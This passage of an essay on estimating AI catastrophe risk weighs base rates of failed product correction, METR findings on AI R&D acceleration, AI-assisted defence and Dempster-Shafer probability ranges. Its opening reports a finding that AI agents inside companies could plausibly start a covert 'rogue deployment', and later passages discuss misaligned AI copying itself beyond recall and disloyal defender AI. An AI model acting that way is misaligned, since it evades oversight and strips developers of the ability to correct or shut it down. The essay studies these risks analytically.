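METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that this possibility is no longer remote. METR, which had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going or spreading it to other companies' computers, so the finding doesn't show that people would fail to stop it.

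Because misaligned AI could spread itself, the historical rate of failed correction underestimates how often it would go uncorrected. The historical rate of deployment despite warnings could be an overestimate, because people are often more careful with things that might spread. Fear of new pathogens, for example, helped persuade biologists to pause recombinant DNA research. But not all AI developers are as careful about releasing copies they can't recall, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

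### Speed

Half of the medicines in Onakpoya's study stayed on sale for six years or more after the first report of harm. Whether a similar delay would be too long for AI depends partly on how much systems improve in the meantime.

METR tried to measure this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of a common capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Results from other reasonable ways of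 analysing the data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, six years would contain as much progress as about 11 years did before. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives roughly 7 to 17 years. These figures assume the new rate holds, and progress on an index is not the same as progress towards being dangerous.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. That supports the AI Futures Project's claim that AI companies would be early and effective users of AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

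Other data from November 2026 point to an even sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen text from the company's own code. A measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Two capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching acceleration. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

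Both trends may have less dramatic explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a 2026 comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that AI assistance was too weak to explain the change then. Anthropic's later speed-up might be the same one-off gain arriving late. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes a similar case about OpenAI's prediction error. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so a sudden improvement could reflect two years of ordinary research producing results at once. If these writers are right, projecting ever faster progress from the data would be a mistake.

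Correction would still be difficult even if AI development did not accelerate. Six years before METR's assessment, ChatGPT was two years from launch. A regulator who took six years to act on a warning about an AI system would be acting on a system that had long been obsolete.

Speed therefore makes the historical rate of failed correction too low an estimate for advanced AI, because some delays that humans once survived might be too long. Speed probably also makes deployment of misaligned AI more likely than the record suggests, though by a smaller amount, since developers in a hurry have less time to find faults. But some AI corrections are faster than drug withdrawals. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and a developer may replace a faulty model within months for commercial reasons alone. Such corrections help only if the developer still controls every copy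 and the replacement doesn't share the fault.

### AI help for the defenders

People trying to stop a harmful AI system could use other AI systems to search for its copies, monitor its actions and repair the software it exploits. Nobody investigating leaded petrol had comparable help, so the historical rate of failed correction is too high an estimate for misaligned AI. Such help could also reduce the number of faulty systems that developers release unknowingly, but it gives managers no new reason to heed a warning.

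Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a precedent from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download many of them. The tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. Google has since added language models to such tools. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A lead of a few months won't help defenders much if they need years to prepare.

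The AI Futures Project agrees that such defences buy useful time while AI systems are close to human ability, but expects them to fail later against a determined and more capable opponent. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad, with a good password protecting against only the second group. People who use AI for defence would also have to worry about whether it is loyal, as intelligence agencies do about their own staff.

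That worry grows if the difficulty premise is true, because the defenders' most capable AI systems might then be misaligned too. Defenders would still have weaker systems they can trust, but it is uncertain how much those systems could do.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No recorded failure of a technology has permanently disempowered humanity. A statistician can turn a record with no disasters into a probability with the *rule of succession*, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule initially treats every disaster rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* cases with no disaster, the estimated probability of a disaster in the next case is 1/(*n* + 2). This is the share of disasters in the record after adding two imaginary cases, one with a disaster and one without.

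The counts in this table are invented.

| Reference class | Cases without a disaster | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that transformed whole economies | 20 | 4.5% |
| Dangerous technologies of every kind | 500 | 0.2% |
| Technologies that closely resemble advanced AI | 0 | 50% |

Neither class contains a disaster, so the first two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 only because they count different technologies. Someone who thinks AI resembles no earlier technology gets 50%, which is the starting assumption and reflects no evidence. The estimates also depend on that assumption. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 2.4% for the first class and 0.1% for the second.

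A forecaster's track record would not settle which figure is better. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

A further problem with counting past disasters is that human extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to record it. Every surviving civilisation therefore has a clean record on that point, however dangerous its history was. Suppose that 100 civilisations each faced a 1% risk of extinction and another 100 each faced a 50% risk. About 99 of the first group and 50 of the second would survive. Philosophers disagree about whether a civilisation's survival is evidence that it was in the safer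 group. Some would treat it as modest evidence, because more of the survivors come from that group, while others would treat it as no evidence, because survivors in both groups would see the same clean record.

The problem applies fully only to extinction. People who had lost control of their future but were still alive could write about it, and smaller disasters leave witnesses. The absence of any recorded case of lasting disempowerment by a technology is therefore better evidence than the absence of extinction.

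### Why a frequency of ordinary launches is not enough

The probability that Carlsmith's argument requires is conditional on his earlier premises, so even a perfect count of how often companies launch products despite warnings would not provide it. Few ordinary launches involve a product whose safe version is much harder to build than the unsafe one.

Another invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 200 products attract serious warnings before launch. Engineers can fix 180 of them within a few months, and managers launch 18 of these (10%) without waiting for the fix. Nobody knows how to fix the other 20, and managers launch 12 of them (60%). Overall, managers launch 30 of the 200 products (15%) unfixed. Someone who applied that 15% to a misaligned system that nobody knew how to fix would underestimate the chance of launch by a factor of four.

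The error could go in the other direction if managers were more willing to abandon a product with no known fix. The AI companies' decisions to hold back models don't show whether managers are, because each company had a remedy it could try.

A similar adjustment applies to correction. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise assumes that misaligned systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. The easy corrections would have happened before then, so the remaining cases would be harder than the average product withdrawal. But damage on that scale would also alarm governments far more than a typical side effect does. Few events in history have been that large, and none were caused by AI, so how much this alarm would help correction is largely a guess.

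### Stating a partly known premise as a range

A single probability can't show whether the evidence about a premise is balanced or almost absent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using Dempster-Shafer theory, an older method that distinguishes the two cases.

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a die with three visible sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. The evidence guarantees a star on only one side in six, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. It rules out a star on two sides, which leaves four that could have one, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6, or 67%. Someone who assumes that the unknown sides resemble the known ones would estimate the probability at 1/3.

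For a claim about AI, an expert divides 100% between evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the share given to evidence for the claim, and Plausibility is that share plus ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the evidence for the claim by the total evidence for and against it.

Separating ignorance from evidence can change what a disagreement appears to be about. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief, meaning evidence for catastrophe, of 0.05%. The sceptics might have had about 50% evidence against catastrophe and the worried group only 0.15%, with ignorance making up nearly all the rest. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked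 them the additional questions needed to check this, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

The next table applies the method to the deployment and correction premises. The division of the evidence is invented for illustration, and the calculation is not Lohn's. The correction row assumes that deployment has happened, and the last row assumes that the evidence for each premise is independent.

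| Premise | For | Against | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Correction fails | 5% | 25% | 70% | 5% | 75% | 17% |
| Both | – | – | – | 1.5% | 60% | 10% |

Reporting only the 10% would hide how little of it came from evidence. The range of 1.5% to 60% also helps identify which research would help. For example, if experiments showed that developers reliably find hidden faults, some of the weight in the correction row would move from "unknown" to "against", and the top of the range would fall.

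The method has weaknesses, and Lohn acknowledges several. Experts still have to put numbers on things they don't know, and they have had less practice at this than at giving probabilities. There are several rules for combining their answers, and these can produce strange results. When experts' evidence conflicts, Belief and Plausibility may not be limits on the probability. A high Plausibility is also easy to misread. With no evidence either way, Plausibility is 100% for any claim, including an alien landing next year, so the 60% in the table mostly reflects a lack of evidence.
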